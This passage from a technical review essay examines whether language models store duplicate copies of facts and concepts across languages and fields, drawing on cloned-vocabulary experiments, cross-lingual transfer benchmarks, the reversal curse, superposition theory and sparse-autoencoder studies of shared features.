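Cloned codes are an artificial worst case, so Howe and Wingate also tested forms that occur in real text. They invented 15,000 people and stated the same facts about them in two formats, short biographies and questions with answers. They then trained networks with 35 million parameters and tested them on completing biographies. A network trained only on biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts. Recall fell to 51.5% when a network also had to learn the questions in separate tokens, and to 18.8% when both formats used the same tokens, as they would in ordinary training. All the networks trained on questions answered nearly all of them correctly.

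So the second format displaced the first instead of helping. Howe and Wingate conclude that the formats competed for capacity and that the less ambiguous one won. But raw storage is very unlikely to have been the limit. At 2 bits per parameter, a network of this size could hold about 70 million bits, or more than 4,000 per person, and one person's few attributes need perhaps a hundred. The formats more likely interfered with each other during training. These are the only results in the study averaged over several runs, with three for each condition.

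For a natural pair of languages, Howe and Wingate trained networks of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia. They compared each network with one trained only on English and with one that used entirely separate tokens for the two languages. The ordinary bilingual networks came much closer to the networks with separate tokens, which suggests that they shared little between the languages. But training lasted only 5,000 steps, far too few for the larger networks, and Howe and Wingate make no claim about greater scale.

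Several features of the main experiments may have made merging harder than it is in practice. The passages were only 64 tokens long, which gives a network little context to work out what an unfamiliar symbol means. The learning rate was constant and very low, at 0.00002, to keep the long runs stable. Better settings might have led the networks to merge the codes, as they led Basareh and colleagues' networks to save space on mirror-image facts. Gwern would expect a higher learning rate to help. Most importantly, the codes had no symbols in common, whereas names, numbers and formulas recur across languages and fields.

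### What makes copies merge?

Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues had already used cloned vocabularies with more conventional training in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024). The method dates back to at least *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020), which describes a "Fake-English" made by adding 2,048 to every token number.

Schäfer and colleagues trained a network with 85 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens from English books. When they split the text equally between two codes, the network reached a perplexity of 26.1, slightly worse than the 25.3 of a network trained on only one code with half as much text. When they split it equally among ten codes, perplexity was about 35.5, better than the 48.4 of a network trained on a single code with a tenth of the text, so training on the other codes now helped. The researchers suggest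 that a network may have to use the same machinery for different codes when it has too little capacity for ten copies. They cite a 2020 study by Philipp Dufter and Hinrich Schütze in which limited capacity improved generalisation between languages, but also a later study in which it made multilingual models perform worse.

An unequal split worked better than an equal one. When 90% of the text was in one code and 10% in the other, perplexity on the rare code was 32.8, which a separate network would need twice as much text in that code to match. The embeddings of matching tokens were noticeably similar (a cosine similarity of 0.28), whereas after equal training they were almost unrelated (0.02). Training steps on one code also moved the parameters in much the same direction as steps on the other. A plausible explanation is that the network first learns to process the dominant code, and can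 then lower its loss on the rare code fastest by connecting it to what it has already learned.

The advantage of an unequal split was greater in a larger network, with about 300 million parameters, which did better on both codes with a 90/10 split than with an equal one. Larger networks may therefore be better at merging when the data are split unequally. Fields also differ greatly in how much text they produce, so a model might connect a little-studied subject to a well-documented one in this way. However, the effect was much weaker for English and French. It faded with longer training, and the researchers found no sign that the unequal split had brought the two languages' representations closer together.

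### Does a fact learned in one language help in another?

Loss and perplexity don't show directly whether a network can use a fact in one code after reading it in another. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed texts stating each fact into the training data 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and then fitted

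accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B,

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B. The transfer score is 100 × β_B/β_A. At 100%, reading a fact in B is as useful for answering in A as reading it in A. At zero, it is useless.

| Languages | 360 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two cloned Englishes | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic | 0.9% | 5.9% |
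| English and Arabic, with Arabic words mapped to English tokens | 12.6% | 12.5% |

The small negative scores are noise around zero. Using nearly twenty times as many parameters did not improve scores for the cloned languages and improved them only a little for English and Arabic. Giving Arabic words the tokens of their English translations helped the smaller model more than the extra parameters did. The same method raised the smaller model's score for English and Russian from 1.9% to 23.3%.

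Shared tokens helped only when they had the same meaning. The score fell from 12.6% to 3.0% when the researchers shuffled the Arabic-English dictionary, and it was −0.3% when they only spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters. The cloned Englishes showed a sharp threshold, with the score rising from 8.6% when matching tokens shared 20% of their embedding to 82.7% when they shared 50%.

Copying starting values between matching tokens raised the score to 78.6% rather than 100%, because the tokens drifted apart during training. Howe and Wingate had found that copying removed the whole penalty. Both results can be true because Howe and Wingate measured the average loss, which a few thousand rare facts barely affect.

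The implications for fields are mixed. Ecology and marketing texts in English share most of their ordinary words and, when they use equations, much of their notation, so they are far better connected from the start than two cloned codes. But they often use different names for the same thing, such as "carrying capacity" in ecology and "market potential" in marketing. They also use some of the same words for different things, and those shared tokens may not help. No one has run the equivalent experiment on fields.

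### Facts that stay in one language in larger models

Experimenters can't control what commercial models are trained on, but they can ask about the same fact in different languages. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested four models with 7 billion parameters in 13 languages. On average, a model could state 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in its best language and 11.8% in a typical one. These models stored many facts that they could produce only in certain languages.

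A model that answers a question correctly in two languages may have stored the fact once or learned it twice. To find out which, Ifergan and colleagues edited the models' parameters. For example, they changed a model's answer to a question in English and checked whether its answer in Russian changed too. When BLOOM, the most multilingual model, knew a fact in one language, it answered correctly in a language with a different script 36% of the time, but only 8.4% of edits carried over between such languages. Edits carried over much more often between languages with the same script. The method depends on how cleanly an edit alters a single fact, but three editing techniques gave similar results.

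*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that avoids facts a model is likely to have read in several languages. Each of its 384 questions comes from an article that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, such as the German article on the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered correctly in the original language, it answered 65% correctly in the other languages. The figure was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese.

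Goldman and colleagues also compared seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, a useful comparison because the models belong to one family. Up to 14 billion parameters, the share of known facts that the models carried over grew rapidly with size. A further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 percentage points. Larger models still answered more questions, but mainly because they knew more facts.

The barrier persists in some newer models. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open models that reason before they answer, including Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. After allowing for how well a model reads each language, they found that a matching script raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 to 13 percentage points, while whether the languages were related made no significant difference. Part of the problem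 was recognising names, since supplying the main name in its original script improved answers by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed, compared with 0.5 when they matched.

These benchmarks could overstate how much transfers, because models may have read an obscure fact in more languages than Wikipedia suggests. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, ruled out this possibility for a small model. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text, after deleting from that text every sentence that mentioned a person or place in their test. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian. Facts about subjects that were common in the English text transferred most often, but not always.

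### The reversal curse

A fact can also take two forms within one language. "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" answers two questions, where Oasis first played and which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. In 2024 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models often learn to answer only the question that follows the order of the original sentence, a failure called the reversal curse. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), a fair test must ask for the inverse of the relation, because swapping the two names does not always give a true statement.

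Some training methods remove the symptom, failure on reversed facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden words as well as predict the next one. On a simple artificial dataset, success on reversed facts rose from almost nothing to nearly 100%. But it fell to zero when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question asks for, so the models had to be trained to produce that name from the rest of the fact.

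Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a single representation of each fact and found little evidence of one. The representations of a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and a simple linear classifier could not distinguish these pairs from certain pairs of unconnected facts. The models probably stored the reverse as a second entry, though the test could have missed a more complicated link. A model can therefore pass a test of generalisation even if its knowledge is compartmentalized.

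### Connecting the copies while answering

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models lack the facts they get wrong or fail to retrieve them. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it in its original Wikipedia passage, and as known if the model could also answer questions about it in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34%.

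GPT-5 recalled facts it had stored 82.9% of the time when the question followed the original order and 74% of the time when the question reversed it. Reasoning before answering reduced this gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, models did about as well or better on reversed questions as on those in the original order, so they could recognise a connection that they couldn't readily produce.

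Within the Gemma 3 family, more parameters clearly helped models store facts but did less to help them recall those facts. Going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that a model had not stored from 85% to 23%. However, the models could not recall many of the additional facts, and the share of all facts that were stored but could not be recalled without reasoning peaked at 40%. The facts come from Wikipedia and may be easier to store than those in specialist texts.

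Reasoning in a different language can also help a model recall a fact it has stored. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) told models to work out where a fact probably came from and then reason in a suitable language. This raised scores on ECLeKTic by 15 points, while reasoning in the language of the question raised them by 6. The models had the same parameters in both cases.

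Models connect different forms most easily when the information is in the prompt. Given the original article, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 94.3% of ECLeKTic's examples correctly in both languages, compared with 34.5% from memory. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of Wikipedia articles in different languages, with the answer in only one of them. GPT-5.5 and other leading models used that article about equally well whether or not it was in the language of the question, while three models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the languages differed. When the articles contradicted each other, though, models tended to follow the one in the language of the question.

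### Why duplicates make a model seem smaller

Suppose a network with N parameters trains on D tokens, split equally between c codes, and learns each code on its own. It then resembles c smaller networks, each with N/c parameters and D/c tokens. Its loss under the scaling law is

L(N/c, D/c) = L₀ + A(c/N)^α + B(c/D)^β.

Both reducible terms grow with c. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss of a network with 1 billion parameters and 131 billion training tokens should rise by about 0.15 nats with two codes and 0.58 with eight. Howe and Wingate measured rises of about 0.15 with two and between 0.35 and 0.44 with eight. By this estimate, their two-code network did no better than two half-sized networks each trained on half the text, while the eight-code network shared some of what it learned across codes. The formula was fitted to different text and much longer passages, so the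 exact match for two codes is partly luck.

Natural models duplicate only part of what they learn. If a fraction f of a model's stored content exists in m copies, distinct content takes up 1 − f + f/m of the space. With half of the content in two copies, that is 75%, so a model with 100 billion parameters would store about as much as a 75-billion-parameter model without duplicates. Separate copies are also more likely than a single shared version to be left out of a narrow network, which has limited room.

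Such a model would be hard to distinguish by its behavior from one that is simply too small, because both lack rare knowledge and both improve with more parameters. A larger model outperforming a smaller one therefore doesn't prove that the smaller one lacked room for a merged solution.

The wasted space matters mainly for facts. Abstractions need little space, so the greater problem for them is that what a model learns from one field improves only that field's copy.

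## How would a shortage of capacity show inside a model?

A model that is too small can make the same mistakes as one that fills its capacity with duplicate features, but their internal activity should differ. A model that is too small should either lack some features or have so many in each layer that they interfere with one another. This interference is possible because a network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

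### Two features in one dimension

Features whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other. If one direction represents French text and another, at right angles to it, represents text about bacteria, a passage's position can change along the first without changing along the second. But a space with m dimensions has room for only m directions that are all at right angles to each other, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions could represent only 4,096 features this way. A language model needs far more features than that to represent words, names and topics.

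In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic used a toy model to show how a network can exceed this limit. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes the setup. A network compresses a list of feature values into a shorter list and then tries to reconstruct the original:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of feature values, h is the shorter list and y is the reconstruction. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

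The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can represent them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is zero, it reconstructs both correctly. If both are 0.8, they cancel and the network detects neither. But when each feature is active in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active in only one input in 10,000. As the features become rarer, this ReLU readout recovers almost all of the variance in both, while any linear readout misses at least half of it.

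Elhage and colleagues' networks learned to pack in extra features when the features were sparse, meaning few were active at once. Language is sparse in this sense, since a passage about bacteria rarely mentions chess or tax law.

### What overlap costs

To read a feature, a network measures how far a point lies along the feature's direction. If another active feature's direction overlaps with this one, part of that feature's value gets into the measurement. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are at right angles.

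Suppose that far more than m directions are spread evenly in m dimensions, and choose the axes so that one of them lies along the first axis. Any other direction has m coordinates whose squares add up to 1. No axis is special, so each square is 1/m on average. The overlap between the two directions is just the first coordinate, so

mean squared overlap ≈ 1/m, and typical overlap ≈ 1/√m.

The typical overlap is 1/64 in a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 1/128 in a layer with 16,384. With so many directions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√m in a layer with m dimensions, however the directions are arranged.

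When k other features are active at full strength, their effects partly cancel, and the total disturbance is typically about √(k/m). With 100 other features active, the disturbance is 0.16 at the smaller width and 0.08 at the larger one, compared with a signal of 1. Halving the disturbance requires four times the width, and so about 16 times as many parameters if the number of layers stays the same.

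In the worst case, the effects all point the same way and add up to k/√m, which is 1.6 at the smaller width, enough to drown out the signal. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that, for a linear readout to work with every combination of k active features, a layer's width must grow roughly with k² but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. Twice as many active features therefore need about four times the width. If the number of active features stays the same, doubling the width squares the total number that a layer can store, for example from a thousand to a million.

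A narrow layer therefore has much more trouble representing many features at once than storing a large total number of them. A question that links bacteria to sales needs features from two fields together, so a shortage of width may affect it more than a question about either field alone. The theorem concerns idealised features, though, and doesn't show that real models fail in this way.

The number of parameters in a network limits how much it can compute far more than how much it can represent. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on families of simple logical tasks, such as reporting whether two particular features are both active. A layer of width m can represent a number of answers that grows exponentially with m. But a network able to compute any task in the family, with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, can produce at most about m²/log m answers, and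 its number of parameters is proportional to m². A particular computation may need far fewer parameters, because the limit applies to networks that can compute every task in the family.

### Missing features or noisy ones?

A network with too few dimensions can either drop features or let them overlap, which is called superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied both outcomes with a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model. The researchers used up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and varied the number of dimensions. They controlled the degree of superposition with weight decay. Strong decay shrank the vectors for rare features to nothing, while a reversed form of decay kept the vectors for all features at about full length.

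With weak superposition, the network represents the most frequent features cleanly and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−a), with a greater than 1, the loss falls as

L ∝ m^(−(a−1)).

For a = 1.2, the loss falls very slowly with width, since halving it takes a network 32 times as wide. This regime resembles the one in Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta, and a small network in this regime would have no feature at all for a rare structure.

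With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between features. The squared overlap is about 1/m, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequency distributions, including ones that weren't power laws. The loss fell faster only when the frequencies fell very steeply (a above about 1.5). A small network in this regime would have a feature for the rare structure but read it less accurately.

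To find out which regime real models are in, Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the grid of numbers that converts the last layer's activity into a score for every possible next token. These directions had a mean squared overlap of roughly 1/m. The researchers then fitted the loss with

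L = C/m^α + L′,

where L′ is the part that doesn't depend on model size. They found α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1, and concluded that language models are in strong superposition and that overlap is an important reason why larger models predict better.

Shi and colleagues object that the measured overlaps concern only the output head and don't identify what causes the loss to fall in the rest of the network. This matters a great deal for abstractions such as saturating growth, which have no token of their own and so no direction of their own in the output head. Randomly scattered directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, so that value is weak evidence of what training has arranged. Wider models in these families usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the layers must add a loss of their own, which they didn't model. They suspect it is about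 as large as the loss from overlap, and expect it to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers rather than width.

A stronger test would change the model's width or how often certain features occur, and check whether the measured overlaps predict the change in loss. Until someone does this, the fit shows only that crowding could explain why small models predict worse.

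### Katta's two models

*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that the theory of superposition, in which a model's capacity depends on its number of dimensions, is inconsistent with scaling laws, which are based on the number of parameters. The argument starts from a 2020 finding by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that a model's loss depends mainly on its number of parameters and hardly at all on its shape. A wide model with few layers can do as well as a narrow one with many if both have the same number of parameters.

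Katta compares two models of the same size, one with twice the width and a quarter of the layers of the other. The widths and layer counts below, and the total of 10 million features, are only examples.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Layers | 32 | 8 |
| Width² × layers (proportional to parameters) | 537 million | 537 million |
| Width × layers (neurons) | 131,072 | 65,536 |
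| Features per neuron | 76 | 153 |

Katta reasons that if the models reach the same loss on the same text, they have presumably learned the same features. Model B must then pack twice as many features into each neuron. Tighter packing works only if features are active less often, but saturating growth comes up equally often for both models because the text is the same. So either the two models have learned different features, or linear superposition within each layer does not fully explain how models represent them.

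The conflict is less strict than it looks. Katta's calculation assumes that both models have reached a theoretical limit on packing. If Model A had room to spare, Model B could pack its features more tightly without needing rarer ones. The calculation also assigns each feature to a single layer, although a network can carry a feature through many. Finally, an equal loss doesn't prove that the features are equally good. Model B might read its features more accurately because it is wider, but lose this advantage because it has fewer layers to process them.

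Katta tentatively suggests that the number of features might grow with the square of the width, or that some features might be spread over several layers. Adler and Shavit's limit on the number of features a network can compute grows roughly with the square of its width, so the first suggestion is plausible for computed features. Two models with the same number of parameters can lack different kinds of capacity, so tests for a shortage should vary width and depth separately.

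### Disorder without a shortage

Some internal defects occur even in networks with ample capacity. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has separate mechanisms for what should be one concept, such as one way of counting bricks and another of counting apples. It is entangled if concepts that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the leaves in the background.

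Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from a set of random variations. A small neural network drew each picture by converting the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form, then trained a second network of the same shape in the ordinary way to draw the same skull.

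The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them in very different ways. Each neuron's activity across the picture can be viewed as an image, so the researchers could inspect every neuron. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and later layers build on it. In the trained network, the hidden layers contain irregular patches, and the symmetry appears only in the output. Changing single parameters in the bred network made the skull open its mouth or wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorted the picture without any recognisable pattern. Networks trained to draw a butterfly and an apple had similar defects.

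Features need not line up with individual neurons, so the trained network might have been orderly when viewed along other directions. To check this, Kumar and colleagues re-expressed its activity along the directions of greatest variation and changed its parameters in random directions. The network still looked disordered. It had the same number of neurons and connections as the bred one, so a lack of room can't explain the disorder. Similarly, Howe and Wingate's networks failed to merge cloned codes even though a merged solution fitted.

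The evidence from language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but said all three times that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 used separate procedures to add different things. But it may have had one procedure that the question about birds failed to activate. GPT-4 answers both questions correctly, but we can't tell from its answers whether it has merged several procedures or has better ones for more kinds of object. Studies of models' internal workings are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite several in which models did arithmetic with rules of thumb, each valid for a certain range of numbers.

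More data might eventually lead a network to unify a concept, perhaps through grokking. Kumar and colleagues doubt that this would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where little text exists. A correspondence between two fields that nobody has written about is an extreme case. They also suggest that a mixture-of-experts model could learn the same principle separately in several experts, although splitting the work between experts might equally keep unrelated concepts apart.

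Two later studies changed the network or the training instead of adding parameters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained similar image networks and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely matched another's in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343, and the remaining neurons had more symmetric patterns. They then measured the share of an image-recognition model's parameters that they could change slightly while the model still recognised the object. Models pruned to the same number of parameters by three standard methods scored zero, so the arrangement of the connections mattered more than their number. Networks also did best at one particular depth for each picture, and making them deeper was as harmful as making them shallower.

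Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that tries to compress the first one's internal activity and reconstruct it. The first network minimises

task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them. The researchers tested this on a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, which learned division modulo 97 from half of the 9,312 possible problems. With weight decay alone, it took a median of 98,000 training steps to solve the other half. With the penalty as well, it took 8,000.

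Those steps exclude training the second network, and the fastest version needs a separate position for every possible input, which is not feasible for language. A version without this requirement still took only 13,000 steps. The penalty also made image networks more regular, but not from every random start. Neither study tested a language model trained on ordinary text. But they show that a network of fixed size can become better organised, so a fractured representation is not in itself a reason to build a larger one.

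### Can sparse autoencoders count the features?

It would be useful to list every feature in a small model and a large one and compare the lists. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction in the dictionary, and zᵢ is how strongly it is active. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most of the zᵢ at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each direction and try to work out what it represents.

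Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, and a dictionary with 512 items can't list more than 512 features, however many the layer contains. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), researchers trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 items on two models that convert text into lists of numbers. One prediction they tested was that large enough dictionaries sometimes contain both a general feature and a more specific version of it, as "growth" and "growth near a limit" might be. They also proved that, under their assumptions, a model's activity can be broken down into features in only one way. If those assumptions hold for real models, there is a true number of features to find, but an autoencoder of a given size may not find it.

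Larger dictionaries don't solve the problem, because an autoencoder can split one feature into several items and still reconstruct the activity well. Shi and colleagues also cite a study in which dictionaries scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from random starting values. Counting items can therefore underestimate the number of features if the dictionary has no room for some of them, or overestimate it if the dictionary has split others.

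Both errors could mislead a search for cross-domain abstractions. Suppose a model has a single feature for saturating growth. A large dictionary may split it into one item for bacteria and another for sales, so that the model appears to have two copies. If the model really has two similar features, a small dictionary may cover both with one item, so that they appear to be a single shared feature. Researchers who give a larger model a larger dictionary will also tend to find more features in it, whether or not it has more. A fair comparison would use the same range of dictionary sizes for both models and then test the findings by changing activity inside the models.

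### Which signs would point to a shortage?

Superposition suggests that a shortage of capacity should leave features missing, noisy, or shared between unrelated meanings. A fourth defect, duplicate features, wastes capacity. The table lists measurements that could detect each defect and the changes most likely to remove it.

| Sign | Measurement | More parameters | Different training | Different data |
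|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare feature is missing | No layer's activity reveals it | Should help | May help the network retain rare examples | More frequent examples should help |
| A feature is present but noisy | Readings get worse as other features become active | Greater width should help | May reduce the most harmful overlaps | More examples may give it a cleaner direction |
| One feature serves unrelated meanings | Changing it alters unrelated answers | Helps if crowding is the cause | Helps if poor organisation is the cause | Texts that separate the meanings may help |
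| One structure has duplicate features | Changing one copy affects only one field | Little reason to expect help | May help | Shared symbols or paired texts may help |

To check for missing features, researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect a property from a layer's activity. In texts about bacteria, for example, a probe might learn to distinguish growth that levels off from growth that continues without limit. If probes fail at every layer of a small model but succeed in a larger one trained on the same text, the small model probably lacks the feature, as in Huang and colleagues' narrow networks. A successful probe is weaker evidence because, according to Shi and colleagues, some combinations of features can be read even from networks with random parameters. The probe must therefore do clearly better on the trained model than on an untrained one. Even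 then, the model may not use the information that the probe detects.

If noise comes from overlap between features, the error in reading a feature should grow as a passage covers more unrelated subjects. Under the simple calculation above, the variance of that error should be proportional to k/m, so a model with twice the width should have half the variance for the same passage. Noise that doesn't shrink with width needs another explanation. Frequent features had smaller overlaps in Liu and colleagues' toy networks, so training on more text about saturating growth might also make that feature easier to read, possibly while making others harder to read.

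A neuron can respond to both French and bacteria even when the model represents them as perfectly separate features, because the features' directions may be rotated relative to the neurons. Such a neuron is therefore not evidence of crowding. To test for crowding, researchers have to find the features' directions and check whether changing one alters answers that depend on the other. Crowding should produce an effect of around 1/√m. A much larger effect suggests either that the two meanings are related or that training has organised them badly.

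To look for duplicates, researchers could train a probe to detect saturating growth in texts about bacteria and test it on texts about sales. If it fails, the model may represent saturating growth separately in the two fields. Training a second probe on sales and measuring the angle between the two probes' directions wouldn't be enough to tell. Garg and colleagues show that the direction a network uses to represent a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it, and that features with strongly overlapping directions can still be perfectly readable. A better test is to suppress the feature found in the bacterial texts. If the answers about sales don't get worse, and the model relies on another feature for saturating growth in sales, it has two copies. A wider layer might make both copies easier to read without merging them.

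## Do larger models share more features between languages and subjects?

If extra parameters help a model unify what it learns, larger models should more often use the same features for the same meaning. In 2025, Anthropic compared two of its models and reported that the larger one shared more features between English, French and Chinese texts. Languages are probably easier to connect than fields of knowledge, but they are convenient to study first because a translation gives experimenters the same content in two forms.

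### The opposite of "small"

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, first traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in each of the three languages. Some features represented the operation (finding an opposite), others the idea of smallness, and others the language of the answer. Of the 27 features the researchers grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the influential features for each one.

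To check that the model relied on these features, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt. Haiku then gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. The replacement worked only at about four times the normal strength, so these features may be only part of the mechanism.

For the comparison with a smaller model, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer they recorded which features were active anywhere in each version, then calculated

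overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version.

If 30 features are active for the English paragraph and 30 for the French one, with 20 in common, the overlap is 20 out of 40 distinct features, or 0.5. The baseline was the overlap between pairs of unrelated paragraphs.

The overlap in features between languages was low near the input and output, where a network deals with particular words, and higher in the middle layers. Overlap was also higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages, which use a different script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as the smaller model did.

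This is the most direct evidence that sharing grows with size, but it comes from only two models that differ in more than size. Haiku may share more because of its training text or the length of its training, or because the dictionary used to list its features splits them less finely. Anthropic doesn't give either model's parameter count, so outsiders can't estimate how much sharing might increase with each tenfold increase in parameters.

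### Overlap in open models

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used the same overlap measure on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so Karne could change the script and keep everything else the same.

| Sentences compared | What differs | Mean overlap |
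|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | Script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | Script, wording and language | 0.39 |
| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

An overlap of 0.39 means that about 56% of the features active for the English sentence are also active for the Russian one, assuming both sentences activate the same number of features. For unrelated sentences, the figure is about 23%. Karne saw the same pattern in Gemma models with 1 and 12 billion parameters, so sharing features between languages doesn't require a very large model.

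Karne also checked the labels that another language model had written for individual features. Features labelled with a meaning failed to respond to that meaning in Serbian up to four times as often as they did within English. Similarly, a feature labelled "growth near a limit" could respond to such growth in bacteria but not in sales, and its label would not show this.

Several things besides size affect how closely a model aligns languages. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) compares two models that process text as images. The larger one aligned languages better in its middle layers, but adding languages and scripts weakened the alignment, as one would expect if languages compete for capacity. The choice of tokens also matters. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) divides vocabularies of equal size among different numbers of languages. English and German became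 strongly aligned at layer 10 when two languages shared the vocabulary, but only at layer 13 when 419 did.

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that patterns of sharing differed between model families but were very similar in two Qwen models. Many of the most consistently shared features marked the end of an answer or the phrase that introduces it. High overlap may therefore partly reflect a text's layout rather than its subject.

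Differences in performance between languages also don't establish whether larger models share more features. On a mathematics test in *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026), the gap between languages shrank from 24.7 points for Gemma-3-1B to 4.1 for the 27B model. However, the larger model answered 93% of the questions correctly, which left little room for a gap. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports no reliable evidence that larger models narrow the gap. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), the gap widened from 8.1 points for a Qwen-3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters to 12.7 for one with 397 billion.

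### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as networks grow and train on more varied tasks, their representations converge on a single statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from text and another from pictures. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that the objects we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

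Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. A vision model processed the pictures and a language model processed the captions. For each item i, the researchers found the k = 10 most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted how many items were on both lists:

alignment = average over i of |N_picture(i) ∩ N_caption(i)| / k

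Two unrelated models would score just under 0.01 here on average, or k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores, which Huh and colleagues took as a sign of convergence. But the scores were still low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama, which means that about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched on average.

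### Correcting for chance, width and depth

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares whole representations instead of lists of neighbours. In its linear form it is

CKA = ‖Cov(X, Y)‖² / (‖Cov(X)‖ ‖Cov(Y)‖),

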